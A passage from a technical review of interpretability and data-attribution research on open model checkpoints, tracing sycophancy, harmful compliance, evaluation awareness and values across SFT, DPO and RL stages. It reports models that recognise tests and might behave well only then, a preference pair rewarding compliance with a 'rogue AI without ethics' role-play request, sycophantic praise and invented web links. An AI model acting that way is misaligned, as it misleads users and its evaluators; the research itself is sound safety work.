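The broader claim that preference training can't be blamed for sycophancy in language models doesn't follow, mainly for a reason that Yang and colleagues raise themselves. Much of the SFT data consists of responses written by frontier models that had already been through preference training. If those models learned to flatter from human ratings, their responses could have passed the habit on. Sycophancy that a model picked up during SFT would then come from another model's preference training. The released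 checkpoints can't rule this out, because the frontier models' training recipes are private.

As a preliminary check, Yang and colleagues scored a set of Reddit replies that users had ranked. These scored lower on the sycophancy direction than either the SFT or the preference data. However, people wrote the replies, and the researchers note that their style differs from that of model-written text, which makes the overall scores hard to compare. Comparing the replies users preferred with the ones they didn't is more informative. The preferred reply scored higher in about 52% of pairs, so this set shows only a faint preference for flattery. That is some evidence against the usual explanation, but the raters whose choices shaped the frontier models may have behaved differently from Reddit users.

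The study's preference data also provides little evidence about human raters. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, a fixed rule produced 125,000 of Olmo 3's preference pairs, and for another 125,000, GPT-4.1 picked the models that would supply the winning and losing responses. A further 10,000 cover longer conversations. The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people reward agreement, and a preference stage built mainly from automated choices is a weak test of that explanation, whatever the result.

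### Questions that released checkpoints can answer

Comparing checkpoints gives stronger evidence when the question is about timing. If a behaviour is present at the SFT checkpoint, then preference training in that pipeline wasn't needed to produce it, whatever the data or the seed. Different kinds of sycophancy can appear at different times. Olmo 3's base model already accepted the user's framing in 86.2% of its coherent responses to ELEPHANT's statements, and SFT raised this only to 89.5%. Validation on the open-ended advice questions rose from 47.1% to 84.1% over the same stage. The poor quality of the base model's responses makes the exact size of that increase uncertain, but 37 points is too large to be explained by filtering alone.

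Checkpoints from each training stage can also show whether unsafe behaviour rose before falling to its final level. On SORRY-Bench, Olmo 3 Think goes from 8.9% unsafe after SFT to 12.2% after DPO, then down to 7.6%. Someone who tested only the base and final models would see a drop from 39.0% to 7.6% and have no reason to look at DPO. The rise matters if another developer builds on the DPO checkpoint or uses the same preference data with a different final stage. Most open-weight models can't be checked for this. Of the five families in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, only OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 have checkpoints for SFT and DPO. For Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, the study had only a base model and a finished assistant.

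Researchers can also compare two finished models built from the same base. Tülu 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct both start from the Llama 3.1 base model, so any difference in their behaviour must come from post-training. Because Llama is only open-weight, researchers can't trace the difference to a specific part of Meta's post-training.

A stage comparison is most useful for deciding what to retrain. The twelve-checkpoint safety study needed about 19,600 responses and a judge to grade them. Its results suggest that DPO is the stage to rerun when studying Olmo 3's harmful answers, and researchers who retrained that stage on changed data have traced harmful compliance to the preference data. Olmo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose most during reinforcement learning, which suggests retraining that stage instead to study this behaviour.

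## Comparing internal representations across released checkpoints

Two checkpoints may answer the same harmful request for different reasons. One checkpoint's internal activations may not distinguish the request from a harmless one, while the other's may clearly do so even though the model still answers. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from the answers alone, so they also examine the activations, usually by training a simple classifier on them called a linear probe.

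### How a probe works

As a model reads a prompt, each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, about 4,000 of them in a model with 7 billion parameters. These numbers are the activations. To build a probe for harmful requests, a researcher records the activations at one layer for many harmful and many harmless requests, then looks for weights $\mathbf{w}$ that make the score

$$
s(x)=\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{a}(x)
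$$

high for the harmful requests and low for the harmless ones. Here $\mathbf{a}(x)$ is the activation for prompt $x$, often taken at its last token. One way to set the weights is to subtract the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, which gives a direction like Yang and colleagues' sycophancy direction. Another is logistic regression, a standard method for fitting a classifier to labelled examples.

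The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve:

$$
\mathrm{AUROC}=P\big(s(x^{+})>s(x^{-})\big),
$$

where $x^{+}$ is a random harmful request and $x^{-}$ a random harmless one. An AUROC of 0.75 means that the harmful request gets the higher score in three out of four such pairs. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect ordering gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank the pairs the wrong way round.

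A probe on a finished model can show that the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, but not when it began to. With earlier checkpoints, a researcher can repeat the measurement throughout training. They can also extract the direction that separates the two kinds of request at each checkpoint and compare these directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. This comparison makes sense because the checkpoints come from one training run. In separately trained models, the same position in the activations would mean different things.

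### Harmful requests through Olmo 3's training

Maruyama and Pace traced harmfulness directions through 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, from the randomly initialised network to the final Instruct model. They took harmful prompts in seven categories, such as violence and financial crime, from the public BeaverTails dataset, and harmless prompts from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. They built each direction from 1,000 harmful prompts and tested it on up to 150 others, always at layer 15, which worked best in the Instruct model.

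The AUROC was above 0.9 at the first checkpoint, before the network had learned anything. Even random parameters give different words different activations, so a probe can separate two sets of prompts if one set contains more words like "steal". The test was also in-distribution, with test prompts from the same datasets as the prompts used to build the direction, so both shared the same telltale words. The early checkpoints revealed this problem. Researchers who probed only the Instruct model would have seen an AUROC near 1 and had no reason to doubt it.

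To remove the word cues, Maruyama and Pace had a language model rewrite the test prompts in different vocabulary. AUROC early in training then fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some kinds of harm, but it stayed near its maximum for violence and privacy, even in the untrained network, so some cue unrelated to meaning remained. They also tried other researchers' test sets. In one, the harmless prompts were copies of the harmful ones that replaced only the harmful content. On this set, the untrained network scored near chance and AUROC rose through training, as expected if the model were gradually learning about harm. When the harmless prompts were also paraphrased, their sentence structure no longer matched that of the harmful prompts, and early AUROC rose again.

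An earlier version of Maruyama and Pace's report includes a control in which they shuffled the "safe" and "unsafe" labels 20 times and built a new direction each time. The average AUROC was 0.51, but individual runs varied widely at later checkpoints. A trained network's activations are so strongly organised that a meaningless split of the data can line up with a real difference by accident. A single high score from a late checkpoint is therefore weak evidence, even when the untrained network scores near chance.

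The directions changed most between the base model and the SFT checkpoint, then stayed similar through DPO and the final model. The directions for all seven kinds of harm moved almost together, and the average activation for harmless prompts followed a very similar path, so the change doesn't establish that SFT teaches the model a new notion of harm. Maruyama and Pace attribute it to a reorganisation of the whole network. They also don't know how many training steps separate the two checkpoints, and the Instruct model appears to have gone through two rounds of SFT.

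In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) measured how many dimensions the activations spread across in checkpoints from OLMo 2, Tülu 3.1 and Pythia. They report that SFT and DPO spread the activations over more dimensions and RLVR concentrated them into fewer. A direction for almost any concept could therefore shift when a new stage begins. To attribute a shift to safety data, a researcher would need to show that it is larger than the shift for an unrelated concept, such as whether a text is about sport.

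### Probe error on matched pairs

Matched data removes much of a probe's ability to rely on words alone. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) found that on many public safety datasets, a probe comes close to its maximum score after only 32 labelled examples. They built six larger datasets from pairs of texts that differ only in the words that decide the label. In the truth dataset, "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true, and the false version replaces "United States Army" with "United States Marine Corps". The Marine Corps is the right answer for other people in the dataset, so the words alone don't show which sentence is false.

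They trained probes on this dataset at several Olmo 3 checkpoints and reported the probe error, which is 1 minus AUROC. With a million labelled examples, the errors were:

| Checkpoint | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining (10,000 steps for 7B, 15,000 for 32B) | 0.286 | 0.177 |
| End of the main pretraining phase | 0.151 | 0.103 |
| End of midtraining | 0.105 | not reported |
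| Released base model | 0.111 | 0.072 |
| After post-training | 0.096 | 0.062 |

The 7B model's error fell by 0.135 during the measured part of the main pretraining phase, and by only 0.015 during all of post-training. Midtraining also had a larger effect than post-training. The SFT, DPO and final checkpoints were within 0.002 of each other, so SFT accounts for nearly all of the post-training gain.

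SFT helped more when labels were scarce. With 1,000 examples, it cut the 7B model's error from 0.21 to 0.16, and DPO cut it further to 0.14. At 32B, the error fell from 0.15 to between 0.10 and 0.11, and DPO made no further difference. Most of the information the probe needs is therefore already in the base model, and post-training makes it easier to find from a few examples.

The truth dataset tests factual knowledge as well as the concept of truth, which limits its use for finding when a model learned the concept. A model that has never learned where Bruce Darnell served can't tell the true sentence about him from the false one, however well it represents truth in general. The fall in error during pretraining may therefore reflect growing knowledge of facts more than a developing concept of truth. Wu and Wei ran the checkpoint comparison only on this dataset, so their results don't show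 when Olmo 3 learned to recognise harmful requests.

### Evaluation awareness before and after SFT

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, matters for safety because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test looks safer than it is. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) tracks this recognition across the base, SFT, DPO and Think checkpoints of Olmo 3 at 7B and 32B.

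The researchers built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts, matched in style, length and topic, that present the same task either as a real user's request or as a test. They then used it to separate 100 real ChatGPT conversations from 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that tests honesty. Every Olmo 3 checkpoint, including both base models, had an AUROC above 0.7 at its best layer. The Olmo models scored below chance at several other layers, so the result depends on the choice of layer. The researchers acknowledge that the MASK prompts also differ from the conversations in topic, style and length. Matching the pairs makes the direction less likely to pick up those differences, but doesn't prevent it from doing so.

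AUROC rose most between the base model and the SFT checkpoint, then levelled off. The directions from the SFT, DPO and Think checkpoints were almost identical, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998, but their similarity to the base model's direction was only 0.72 at 7B and 0.83 at 32B. Other researchers have rerun the early part of SFT to look for what in the data caused the change.

Heidari and colleagues also measured how often the models mentioned being tested. Each checkpoint responded three times to each of 1,000 MASK prompts, and GPT-5.4 scored every response from 0 to 3, where 0 means no awareness, 1 means a weak or ambiguous sign, 2 means an explicit statement, and 3 means the model changes its behaviour because of the test.

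| Checkpoint | 7B, any sign (%) | 7B, score 2 or 3 (%) | 32B, any sign (%) | 32B, score 2 or 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| SFT | 3.7 | 0.2 | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| DPO | 2.5 | 0.2 | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Think | 3.2 | 0.2 | 6.1 | 0.1 |

Heidari and colleagues conclude that models tend to mention tests more often as their internal representation of testing improves. The table only partly supports this. The whole increase after SFT comes from responses with a score of 1, and clear statements were slightly more common in the base models. The base models answered directly, while the Think models wrote out their reasoning first, which gave the judge more text to search for hints. At 32B, the rate of mentions rose from 3.8% to 6.1% between DPO and Think, although the direction hardly changed.

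The probe's scores are also only weakly linked to the models' statements on individual prompts. If both measured the same thing, models should mention a test most often on the prompts that the probe scored as most test-like. For the 7B Think model, the rank correlation between probe scores and mentions of a test was at most 0.159, compared with 0.124 for a random direction. Models rarely mentioned a test, and when about 97% of responses score zero, even a perfect ranking would give a correlation of only roughly 0.3. Still, the probe did little better than the random direction for this model and no better for the 32B Think model.

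To test for a causal link, the researchers added the direction to the activations as the model responded, a method called steering that Yang and colleagues also used. This took 3,374 steering runs and far more computation than the probes. Pushing activations towards the "test" side raised the average judge score by up to about 0.7 points in the 7B Think model and 0.2 in the 32B one. Their abstract reports that this effect grew with each training stage, but it did so only at 7B. At 32B, it was strongest in the base model, fell after SFT and rose again in Think.

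Steering shows that activity along this direction can make a model talk about tests. The researchers didn't score the answers to the MASK prompts for honesty, so they can't tell whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. They could study that by steering the same checkpoints towards and away from the "test" side and counting how often each one lies.

### Information that doesn't reach the answer

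Laubrock compared what a probe can extract from a model with what the model answers when asked. He gave six base models and their post-trained versions German texts and asked whether a human or an AI had written each one. The texts were short chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. Laubrock scored both the probes and the answers with

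$$
d'=\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUROC}),
$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. A $d'$ of zero is chance, and a negative value means that the model leans towards "AI" more strongly for human texts than for AI texts.

The probes did well, with a median $d'$ of 1.35 on the chats (an AUROC of about 0.83), 2.66 on the newspaper articles and 3.70 on the summaries. The models' own answers were mostly near chance or below it. After post-training, Qwen3 8B had a $d'$ of −1.01 on the newspaper articles (an AUROC of about 0.24).

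On all three kinds of text, the probes did no better than a classifier that only counted words. In Gemma 3 and Qwen3, a probe trained on newspaper articles ranked the chats the wrong way round, because features that mark AI writing in a newspaper article can mark human writing in a chat. The models' activations therefore contain cues to who wrote a text, but no single signal for AI authorship that works for every kind of text.

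Post-training lowered $d'$ for the answers by 0.34 on average across the six model families, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.56. The size of the drop varied with the wording of the question, and only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and text type fell under all three wordings that Laubrock tried. Three of the base models, OLMo 2, Apertus 1.5 and Olmo 3, have a checkpoint for each stage, so he could see when their answers changed:

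| Model and texts | Base | After SFT | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, textbook summaries | −0.12 | −0.50 | −0.44 |
| Apertus 1.5, textbook summaries | 0.43 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Olmo 3 Think, newspaper articles | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Apertus 1.5, chats | −0.23 | −0.73 | −0.70 |
| OLMo 2, chats | −0.07 | 0.38 | 0.28 |

In each row, most of the change came during SFT, although OLMo 2's answers about chats improved. But Olmo 3 Instruct's answers about chats got worse only during DPO, and Apertus's answers about newspaper articles didn't clearly change at any stage.

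Because the checkpoints came from the same training run, Laubrock could also use activation patching to transfer parts of one model into another. He ran a base model and its SFT version on the same prompt, then replaced some of one model's activations with the other's. At layer 16 of 32 in Apertus, giving the SFT model the base model's activations for the text itself left $d'$ near zero, at −0.11. Patching in the activations for the words after the text, which included the question, raised $d'$ to 0.41, almost the base model's 0.43. In the middle of the network, the difference between the two checkpoints was therefore mainly in the activations at the question, where the model uses what it has read to form its answer, and a probe applied only to the text would have missed most of it.

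However, the change began earlier in the network. Laubrock also used model stitching, which joins the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of the other. Apertus with its first 8 layers from the SFT model and the rest from the base model scored −0.50, and the reverse combination scored 0.59. So the early layers were enough to carry the effect of SFT into the base model, or to remove it from the SFT model. But −0.50 is worse than either original model's score, so some of the effect comes from the mismatch between the parts. The combined models scored much like the originals on a control task about facts, but the models were already good at that task, and small disturbances matter more when a model is near chance.

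Post-training can also improve how well a model uses the information it represents. Laubrock gave the models negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Probes could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several base models' answers didn't make this distinction until after post-training. Probe scores alone wouldn't have predicted this improvement or the decline on the German texts.

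### From a probe to a claim about behaviour

A probe shows that information is present in a network, not that the network uses it. Steering tests whether a direction can affect the output, but the result depends on which model the researcher steers. Maruyama and Pace added harmfulness directions from six checkpoints to the Instruct model, which normally refused about 31% of their test prompts. Directions from the start of pretraining produced nonsense or had no reliable effect on refusals. Directions from after about 100,000 steps had a modest effect, and directions from post-training had a strong one. The early directions may not capture harm, or the network may have changed so much afterwards that they no longer fit the Instruct model. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to steer each checkpoint with its own direction, and refusal rate would be a poor measure for base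 models, which rarely refuse the way an assistant does.

Steering the activations towards the harmful side sometimes made the Instruct model refuse almost everything, but steering them the other way lowered its refusal rate only slightly. Refusal must therefore depend on more than the harmfulness direction, so a monitor that read only that direction could misjudge whether the model was about to refuse.

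Patching has an advantage over steering because it inserts activations that another checkpoint produced, whereas a steering vector can push the network into states it would never reach by itself. But patching only locates a difference between two checkpoints and doesn't identify which training examples caused it.

Laubrock also fine-tuned the OLMo 2 7B base model on 20,000 conversations from its original SFT data. In one version, he added roughly 2,000 questions about who had written a German news text, with correct answers. Other versions had no added questions, random answers, answers based on how formal the text sounded, or questions on a different subject. He trained each version with three seeds.

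Training on the correct answers improved the model's judgments of newspaper articles and textbook summaries but reversed its judgments of chats. On the chats, the retrained model's answers followed a probe that Laubrock had trained on news texts in the base model. The base model's activations therefore already contained the cues that the fine-tuned model relied on, and about 2,000 examples were enough to connect them to its answers.

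The experiment shows that a small amount of SFT data can change how a model uses what it represents. Laubrock used a small sample of the original SFT data and a lighter form of fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show that the original data changed OLMo 2's judgments in this way. To test that, a researcher would have to identify the examples in the full dataset that might have had this effect and rerun SFT without them.

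## Predicting a stage's effects from its released training data

Testing a guess about which examples matter by removing them and rerunning the stage takes a training run for each guess. A researcher can first try to predict the stage's effect from its data, and a fully open release contains everything needed to do this. The researcher runs the data through the checkpoint from before the stage without updating its weights, records the internal activations, and uses them to estimate how the stage will change the model. The researcher then compares the estimate with the actual change in the checkpoint from after the stage. If the method works on past stages, it may also work on data that nobody has trained on yet.

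Yang and colleagues calculated sycophancy scores in a similar way, but the scores ranked datasets and did not estimate how much a training stage would change the model.

### Forecasting Olmo 3's values

Sun, Conmy and Engels made this kind of prediction for Olmo 3 7B Instruct in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*. A value here is a consideration, such as child safety, trauma responsiveness or luxury, that tips an answer when a question has no single right one. The researchers measured 265 values with about 44,000 questions, each setting two values against each other. A language model judged how strongly each answer favoured either value, and the researchers combined these judgments into one score per value, much as chess ratings combine the results of games.

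Safety-related values rose during SFT and fell during DPO, consistent with Latif and colleagues' counts of unsafe answers. The final reinforcement-learning stage changed these values little.

To forecast the DPO change, the researchers ran both responses in each preference pair through the model and subtracted the rejected response's activations from the preferred one's. They also built a direction $\mathbf{w}_v$ for each value $v$ from example answers that favour or oppose it. The forecast for a value is the dot product of its direction with the average difference:

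$$
f_v=\bar{\mathbf{d}}\cdot\mathbf{w}_v,\qquad \bar{\mathbf{d}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\mathbf{a}(x_i,y_{w,i})-\mathbf{a}(x_i,y_{l,i})\right].
$$

Here is an invented example in which the activations have only two numbers. The first is high when a response is cautious, and the second is high when it is warm. The dataset has three pairs:

- In the first pair, the preferred response cheerfully helps with a doubtful request that the rejected one declines, and the difference is (−0.8, 0.3).
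- In the second, the preferred response is less cautious and less warm, and the difference is (−0.4, −0.5).
- In the third, the preferred response is more cautious and warmer, and the difference is (0.3, 0.5).

The average difference is (−0.3, 0.1), so this data favours less caution overall, though one pair favours more. The last column below gives made-up values for the changes measured after training.

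| Value | Direction | Forecast | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | (0.8, 0.6) | −0.18 | −0.5 |
| Trauma responsiveness | (0.6, 0.8) | −0.10 | −0.6 |
| Goal orientation | (−0.6, −0.8) | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| Luxury | (−1, 0) | 0.30 | 0.4 |

Spearman's correlation compares the order of the forecasts with the order of the measured changes. Child safety is lowest and trauma responsiveness second lowest in the forecast, and the measured changes reverse these two. The other two of the four values have the same rank in both orders. Since two values are out by one place each, the correlation is $1-\frac{6\times 2}{4\times 15}=0.8$.

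On the real data, with thousands of numbers per activation, Sun and colleagues got 0.741. A 1% sample of the data gave similar forecasts.

The correlation is high for a method that involves no training, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. In the invented example, dropping the warmth number leaves the order of the forecasts unchanged, so caution alone gives a correlation of 0.8. Sun and colleagues found something similar in Olmo 3, where most of the change in values during DPO came from the model refusing less often. They think their method is probably picking up this one shift. Many values, such as child safety, often call for a refusal, so they rise and fall together. The 265 values therefore amount to far fewer than 265 independent tests, and the result is much weaker evidence about values that have little to do with refusal.

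The method also predicts only how the changes in values rank, not how large they are. The directions may share a component that almost any dataset would activate, so a positive dot product doesn't show that a value will rise. It is informative only when compared with the dot products for the other values.

In two further experiments, the researchers trained the Olmo 3 SFT checkpoint on 16,000 pairs, once with the original labels and once with the preferred and rejected labels swapped. Swapping the labels did not simply reverse the change, which it should have done if the arithmetic held and only the difference between the responses mattered. The swapped labels clearly raised the values associated with refusal, while the original labels produced smaller and less predictable changes. The model already leaned towards refusing, and pushing it further that way seems to have been easier than pushing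 it back.

In the other experiment, a model was trained on a public dataset in which the preferred response is the less harmful of the two. The forecast was that the model would become safer, but it became less safe. Even the preferred responses were often worse than what the model would have written by itself, which can't be seen from the difference between the two responses in a pair.

### Forecasting without a list of behaviours

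Sun and colleagues had to choose their values in advance, whereas Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, looked for any concept that the preference data favours. Most of the latter group work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks. They used Dolci, Ai2's post-training data for Olmo 3, whose preference set for the Instruct model has 259,922 pairs. To check their predictions, they trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci's SFT data for two passes and then on its preference pairs for one. The main test of the method therefore uses two checkpoints they trained themselves rather than released Olmo checkpoints.

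They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many features respond to one recognisable concept, such as apologies or religious scripture. The researchers trained a dictionary of about 65,000 features on the SFT model, so it covers concepts that the model represents before preference training.

The feature-conditioned method starts from concepts in the responses. The researchers grouped features that tend to be active on the same texts, which gave 814 clusters. For each pair $i$ and each cluster $R_m$, they computed

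$$
u_{i,m}=\frac{1}{|R_m|}\sum_{g\in R_m}\left(\mathbf{1}\{c_{i,g}>0.01\}-\mathbf{1}\{r_{i,g}>0.01\}\right),
$$

where $c_{i,g}$ and $r_{i,g}$ are the shares of tokens on which feature $g$ is active in the preferred and the rejected response, and $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. Take a cluster of ten features related to refusal, and a pair whose preferred response complies while the rejected one declines. If six of the features pass the threshold only in the rejected response and the other four pass it in both, $u$ is −0.6.

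Next, they sorted the pairs into 512 topic groups, using the concepts present in either response and ignoring which response was preferred. Sorting by the difference between the responses would have guaranteed that every group showed a difference. They then compared the average $u$ inside each group with the average across all other pairs. If refusal features average −0.30 among pairs about fictional crimes and −0.05 elsewhere, the data discourages refusal on that topic more than it does in general. Subtracting the outside average also removes effects that run through the whole dataset, such as preferred responses being longer. Finally, they split the data in half and kept only the effects that had the same sign in both halves.

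For the prompt-conditioned method, the researchers grouped the features active in prompts, and separately grouped response features whose activity differs between the two responses in similar ways. For each kind of prompt, they took the pairs that express it most strongly and compared the differences between preferred and rejected responses in those pairs with the differences in all other pairs. This can separate data that rewards refusing dangerous requests from data that rewards refusing ordinary requests for advice, which a count of refusals over the whole dataset would mix together.

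To test the forecasts, Bhalla and colleagues sampled responses to Dolci prompts from the Llama model before and after DPO and measured how much each feature cluster changed. The feature-conditioned forecasts explained 90% of the variation in the measured changes ($R^2$ = 0.9), while the prompt-conditioned forecasts explained 58% ($R^2$ = 0.58). The researchers attribute the lower figure to how rare each prompt cluster is, often only about 0.1% of the data, or roughly 260 pairs.

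An $R^2$ of 0.9 measures how well the forecasts fit feature activity on prompts from the model's own training dataset, not the share of behaviours that can be predicted. A few clusters with large changes can raise it even if the forecasts for small clusters are poor. The concepts that stand out in the feature-conditioned method are common ones, such as formatting, stock refusals and an assistant-like tone. A rare and dangerous behaviour might barely affect the $R^2$, whether or not the method predicted it.

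### The behaviours that the forecasts flagged

The feature-conditioned method identified groups of Dolci pairs in which the preferred response complies with an unsafe request and the rejected one refuses. Many of the requests are framed as fiction. In one example from Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a post that accompanies the paper, the prompt casts the model as a rogue AI in a world without ethics and asks it to find a dealer who sells a certain substance, and the preferred response goes along with the request.

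The Llama model did become less safe during DPO on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and XSTest, which also includes harmless requests that sound dangerous. The researchers saw the same drop in Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3.1 32B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama trained on the Tülu 3 data. But the models also refused fewer harmless requests after DPO, which a developer would want. Preference training made them more willing to answer in general, the single shift that Sun and colleagues suspected was behind their own result.

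Developers already test for safety, so the case for forecasting is stronger for behaviours they wouldn't think to test. For example, the prompt-conditioned method found a cluster of fan-fiction requests in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills nearby fish. In these pairs, the preferred response writes the scene in detail and the rejected response politely declines. After DPO, the model wrote such stories enthusiastically.

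The same method flagged three other changes, and the trained model showed all of them. It praised users who asked pseudo-profound questions about physics, got better at naming the benchmark a question came from, and gave more web links in answers on sensitive subjects. Almost all of the links were made up. Goodfire had expected DPO to raise sycophancy in general, but the results of its overall sycophancy tests were about neutral. An average over many subjects can hide a narrow rise like the one on physics questions.

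*Anatomy of Post-Training* is the paper that Ai2 described on 9 September 2026, although Ai2 (2026) doesn't give its title. Ai2 calls the method "predictive data debugging", as does Goodfire's post, which presents the paper as the full account. Leon Bergen and Ekdeep Singh Lubana, the two researchers whom Ai2 quotes, co-wrote the paper, and Ai2's article and Goodfire's post both describe the dying fish.

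According to the paper's appendix, the only official checkpoints Goodfire used were the SFT ones. For the comparison after DPO, the team reran Ai2's recipe with the original data and used the new run as its control. Ai2's article could leave the impression that Goodfire compared its results only with published Olmo models, because Bergen says in it that the team could measure effects against Ai2's official checkpoints.

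### Trying to prevent the forecast changes

Bhalla and colleagues then tried to stop DPO from teaching the unwanted behaviours, using four techniques:

- Data filtering removes the examples, or the individual words, that carry the unwanted concept.
- Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, so that the model has less reason to adopt it when the instruction is absent.
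- Activation steering pushes the activations along the concept's direction during training, for the same reason.
- Reward shaping changes the loss.

Reward shaping keeps every preference pair in the dataset but gives less weight to pairs that teach an unwanted behaviour and more to pairs that oppose it. In DPO, the gradient from each pair is proportional to a weight, $1-\sigma(\beta\Delta_i)$, where $\Delta_i$ is how much more the log-probability of the preferred response has risen than that of the rejected one. At the start $\Delta_i$ is zero, so every pair has a weight of 0.5. Reward shaping changes the weight to $1-\sigma(\beta\Delta_i+\lambda s_i)$, where $s_i$ measures how much more the preferred response expresses a chosen concept and $\lambda$ sets the strength. If the concept is compliance with unsafe requests, a pair that rewards compliance, with $\lambda s_i$ at 2, starts with a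 weight of 0.12. A pair that rewards refusal, with $\lambda s_i$ at −2, starts at 0.88.

The researchers first tested the techniques on habits they had planted in the data. To plant a habit of mentioning goblins, they rewrote about 87,000 SFT responses and generated 13,680 new preference pairs, around 5% of each dataset. The resulting model mentioned goblins in about half of its responses, and each of the four techniques lowered that rate. Filtering out words worked less well for diffuse habits such as formality, which are not tied to particular words.

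On the real safety problem, reward shaping was the only technique that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests across the four models without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. It kept much of the accuracy gained during DPO. Filtering can only stop the data from teaching a behaviour, while reward shaping can also strengthen the opposite one. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, and the researchers dropped it from these experiments. Steering the preferred responses weakened the model's refusal direction, and steering the rejected responses worked better. The paper's best results came from changing the loss, although Goodfire's post says that training on the "debugged dataset" improves both safety and performance.

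The rarer behaviours were harder to remove. The best technique reduced all four on average, but the reduction was statistically significant only for the invented links, and even those stayed above their level before DPO. For the fan fiction, the researchers deleted the preference pairs that contained relevant phrases, but DPO still made the model more willing to write it. They then found a much larger cluster of similar stories in the SFT data. They think the SFT model already had the habit and that other fan-fiction pairs in the preference data strengthened it. The forecast was right about the behaviour, but the examples it identified were not the only source.

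### When a forecast can replace a rerun

A forecast is good enough for deciding what to examine. A developer with ten candidate preference datasets could forecast the effects of all ten, read the pairs behind the most worrying forecasts, and train on only one or two. An auditor could use the fan-fiction method to decide which tests to write. A wrong forecast wastes some effort, but a later test of the trained model can catch the error.

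It is much less reliable for estimating how large a change will be. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, forecast the results of fine-tuning on data that looks harmless but shifts a model's preferences, for example towards pandas. They averaged an untrained model's activations over the dataset, added this average to its activations as it answered questions such as "What is your favourite animal?", and counted how often it named the target. These are their results for Qwen3 14B:

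| Target | Before fine-tuning (%) | Forecast (%) | After fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The forecasts for the panda and the United Kingdom are close. The forecast for Reagan has the right direction but is far too small, and the one for New York City has the wrong direction. Even fine-tuning on ordinary data lowered the preference for New York to 0.8%, so the biased examples probably didn't cause the drop. The method takes about 20% of the computing time of fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues tried a range of strengths for the added average and reported the best result. If "best" means closest to the fine-tuned model, choosing that strength requires training that model first.

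Forecasts like these leave out the training settings, which can determine whether the data has any effect. Averaging over pairs weights them all equally, which is accurate only at the first step of DPO. After that, a pair counts for less as the model learns it. By the time $\Delta_i$ reaches 5, a pair's weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.38 with $\beta=0.1$, but to about 0.00005 with $\beta=2$, the value that Bhalla and colleagues used for the goblin data. At that weight, the pair has almost no further effect on training. They also found that the planted preference pairs alone did not teach the new habits at their usual settings. They had to plant the habits in the SFT data as well, or else lower $\beta$ and raise the learning rate, which reduced the model's general ability. Whether the same pairs taught a habit therefore depended on the settings and the starting model. *Value Drifts*, a study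 of how models come to express values during post-training, measures the effects of the algorithm and the dataset separately, which a forecast from the data alone cannot do.

Another difficulty is that examples affect each other. Bhalla and colleagues model a preference as a sum of separate concepts, and they report that their techniques fail mostly where this is false. When they trained against a single formatting habit, such as bold text, the model also used fewer tables and emojis. Arora, Schluter and colleagues, in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behavior*, point out that training a model in one value can change its behaviour on another. A forecast that adds up the examples one at a time will miss such effects. A small sample will also miss rare clusters. The 1% that was enough for Olmo 3's values would contain about 2,600 Dolci pairs, and only two or three of them would come from a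 cluster that makes up 0.1% of the data.

A good correlation over hundreds of values or clusters also doesn't show which examples caused a particular change. Every dataset has some pairs that score highest for a behaviour, even if the dataset had no effect on it. The direct test is to remove the suspected pairs and train again. Goodfire did this in other work on OLMo 2 7B, and it cut compliance with certain harmful requests by 63%. In August 2026, Ai2 described a test that needs less compute. Researchers scored Olmo 3's public training documents by their influence on an ability, then had the model "unlearn" the most influential ones to see whether the ability got worse. But unlearning is extra training on a model that has already been trained on the documents, and it can damage related abilities, so its result may differ from that of a model that never trained on them.

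## Retraining one stage with changed data

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao of Caltech and Santiago Aranguri of Goodfire repeated OLMo 2 7B's DPO stage dozens of times from the released SFT checkpoint, each time removing or relabelling different preference pairs. One of these reruns reduced the model's compliance with certain harmful requests.

### A harmful behaviour that appears during DPO

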